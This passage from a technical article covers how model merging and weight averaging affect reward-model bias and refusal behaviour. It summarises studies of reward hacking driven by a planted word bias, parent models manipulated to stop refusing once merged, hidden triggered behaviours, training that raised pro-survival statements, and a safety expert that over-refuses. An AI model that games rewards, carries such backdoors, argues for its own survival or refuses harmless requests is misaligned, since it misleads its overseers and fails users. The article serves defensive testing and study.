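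*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the errors that can cause this from those that can't. Suppose answer A deserves a score of 5 and answer B deserves 4, but every reward model overrates B by 2 because it is longer. The average is then 5 for A and 6 for B, so the worse answer wins. A warning based on disagreement would not be triggered, because the reward models all give the same scores. If they overrated both answers by 2, the choice would still be correct, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the order. Training can exploit errors that remain after averaging only if they vary from answer to answer and are common to all the reward models.

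WARM has the same weakness. In the formula with p², a feature that every run learns keeps its full strength and so gains relative to rarer features. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every parent relies mainly on the length of a summary, the fused model will probably do so too. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly judges that ensembles and weight averaging make reward models more robust but leave blind spots.

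*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tested WARM on a bias of this kind. The researchers trained a language model so that its better answers to certain prompts tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse answers didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer contained the word in 41.21% of the resulting comparisons, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. A survey of people found a similar imbalance. An ordinary reward model trained on these comparisons learned to favour the word itself, preferring the version with "AI" in 76.9% of pairs that were otherwise alike.

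The researchers then used WARM and two other methods for making reward models more robust. InfoRM limits how much information about an answer can reach the score, and RRM adds training examples meant to separate an answer's content from irrelevant features. At the start, about 19% of the language model's answers contained the word. After reinforcement learning, the results were:

| Reward model | Highest share of answers with "AI" | Win rate against the starting model |
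|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

WARM reached its maximum fastest. This fits the prediction that averaging preserves what all the parents learned, but Hahm and colleagues didn't compare WARM with its parents, so the table doesn't show that averaging made the bias worse. WARM also produced the best answers by far. In this experiment, quality and bias were so closely linked that optimizing for either was likely to increase the other. Even four external reward models with no preference for the word increased its frequency in best-of-N sampling, because the answers that contained it were better.

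Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and bias deliberately, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training. When they removed the link, the bias didn't grow. But in another best-of-N test, an ordinary reward model picked up the bias when only 5% of the comparisons favoured the word. The same training procedure also increased more harmful tendencies, including sexist claims, brand promotion and statements in favour of the model's own survival.

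To remove such a bias, a developer has to change the data or use a reward model that doesn't share it. High accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't rule out the bias, since those comparisons usually contain it too. A better test is to train a language model against the fused reward model and have people, or a judge with different training, inspect its answers.

### Refusals after fusion

Fusion can affect safety more directly when the parents are language models that respond to users. Safety training teaches these models to refuse harmful requests. It usually comes after pretraining, so its effect is part of the task vector, and averaging can shrink that effect like any other change to the weights.

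The simplest case is fusing an instruction-following model with the pretrained model it came from, which can restore calibration, as described earlier. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* also measured the effect on safety, using Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with shares from 0.1 to 0.9. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, safety scores fell as the pretrained model's share grew, then settled near that model's level, at roughly 43–60%. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. Fusion therefore made the models less restrained without adding much hazardous knowledge.

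The paper argues that such a fusion is always at least as safe as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. The measurements are consistent with this, but it isn't a general rule, because a fused network can do worse than both of the networks it was made from. The comparison is also little help to a company that was going to offer the instruction-following model, because the fused model would be less safe for its users than that one.

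Results are better when every parent has kept its safety training. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) fused five specialised versions of safety-trained language models in all ten pairs, and the fused models refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests. However, the parents shared their starting weights and safety training, so averaging was unlikely to weaken that training, and plainly worded requests are the easiest to refuse.

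It is harder to keep a merged model safe when only some of its parent models are safe. Hammoud and colleagues reported in 2024 that common merging methods pass on a parent's poor safety behaviour along with its expertise. Many specialised models pose this risk because fine-tuning for a subject such as medicine can unintentionally weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

### Parents that are safe only on their own

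An attacker can also prepare models that refuse harmful requests when tested alone but stop refusing them once merged, as *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) showed. In its experiments with nine language models and four merging methods, the share of harmful answers after merging rose to as much as 85.4%.

These are new errors in the strict sense, and no test of the parents' own answers could have predicted them. The earlier lower bound gives their minimum rate. If two parents each refuse 95% of the test requests and the fused model refuses only 14.6%, then for at least 75.4% of all test requests, both parents refuse and the fused model answers.

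The result shows what can happen when someone deliberately manipulates the parent models, but not how often ordinary parents behave this way. Promptfoo's *Merging Latent Malice*, an entry in the security company's vulnerability database, lists task arithmetic, TIES and DARE among the affected methods and notes that the findings haven't been independently verified.

Averaging might also weaken a hidden behaviour. If only one of five parents has learned it, an equal average keeps a fifth of that parent's changes. The behaviour would weaken further under the p² argument, to a twenty-fifth of its original strength in a two-layer network. Ramé and colleagues suggest that averaging could reduce biases in a similar way, citing earlier work on fusion and forgetting by Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava.

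This dilution works only if some parents lack the behaviour. If the common starting model already has it, every parent probably does too, which leaves no unaffected model to average in. The behaviour must also get weaker as the weights shrink, but the manipulated models show that it can get stronger. WARM's evidence concerns scattered labelling errors, which differ from run to run because they aren't deliberate. A developer shouldn't rely on fusion to remove unwanted behaviour from a model of doubtful origin.

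### Methods that try to keep safety behaviour

Several methods treat safety as another skill to carry over to the merged model. The simplest interpolates between two task vectors, one from training on a subject and one from safety training.

In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues developed this kind of interpolation into a method called MergeAlign and applied it to versions of Llama 3 specialised in medicine and finance. The models became substantially safer, with little or no loss on tests of their subject. The parent models had complementary strengths, one in the subject and the other in refusing harmful requests, so there was much to gain from combining them.

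Hammoud and colleagues instead proposed including safety examples in the data used to choose the merging coefficients. Without them, a search that scores mixtures only on medical knowledge gives no credit for refusing dangerous requests.

*AlignMerge* (2025) adds a safety constraint to the merging itself to keep the merged model close to a parent chosen as the safety expert. In its examples, plain merging produced a small but important set of answers that had clearly drifted from the safety expert's behaviour but were not toxic enough for an automatic filter to catch. AlignMerge's answers stayed closer to that behaviour. This comparison is partly circular, because one of the scores used to judge the answers is also the one the method constrains. The evaluation's separate toxicity and refusal scores are better evidence.

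The safety expert is an imperfect model to copy because it may refuse too much. AlignMerge's examples include an expert that refused to discuss protests or security training at all, though the merged model didn't do this. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging methods didn't resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. A low rate of harmful answers after merging needs to be read together with the rate of unnecessary refusals, because a network that declined every request would score perfectly on a test of harmful requests but be useless.

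All these results come from the methods' own developers. They show that merging can preserve or add safety behaviour under the conditions tested, but merging other models may not.

### Testing the fused model

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. The companies warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without hurting its performance on tasks, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A developer who tests only how well a fused model writes code or summaries could miss the weakened protections.

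The guidance also advises organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming with a cryptographic signature that a file is the one its developer published. Testing behaviour can't replace this check, because a hidden behaviour may appear only in response to a trigger that no tester thinks of. Fusion creates a new file that the parent models' signatures don't cover, so a developer should verify every parent before merging, record the parents and coefficients, and sign the result.

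Tests of the fused model should then cover at least:

- harmful requests, including ones in the parents' special subjects and in every language the model will serve
- harmless requests that resemble harmful ones
- the same requests to each parent, so that new failures can be distinguished from inherited ones

A developer has to repeat the tests whenever a parent or a coefficient changes, since a different mixture is a different network. The number of test requests also matters. If a fused model answers none of 500 randomly chosen harmful requests, its true rate of answering such requests could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would give about 6,000 harmful answers to a million such requests. For this reason, and because any test can miss triggers, the guidance recommends keeping separate safeguards around the model, such as filters on requests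 and answers, limits on access, and human oversight.
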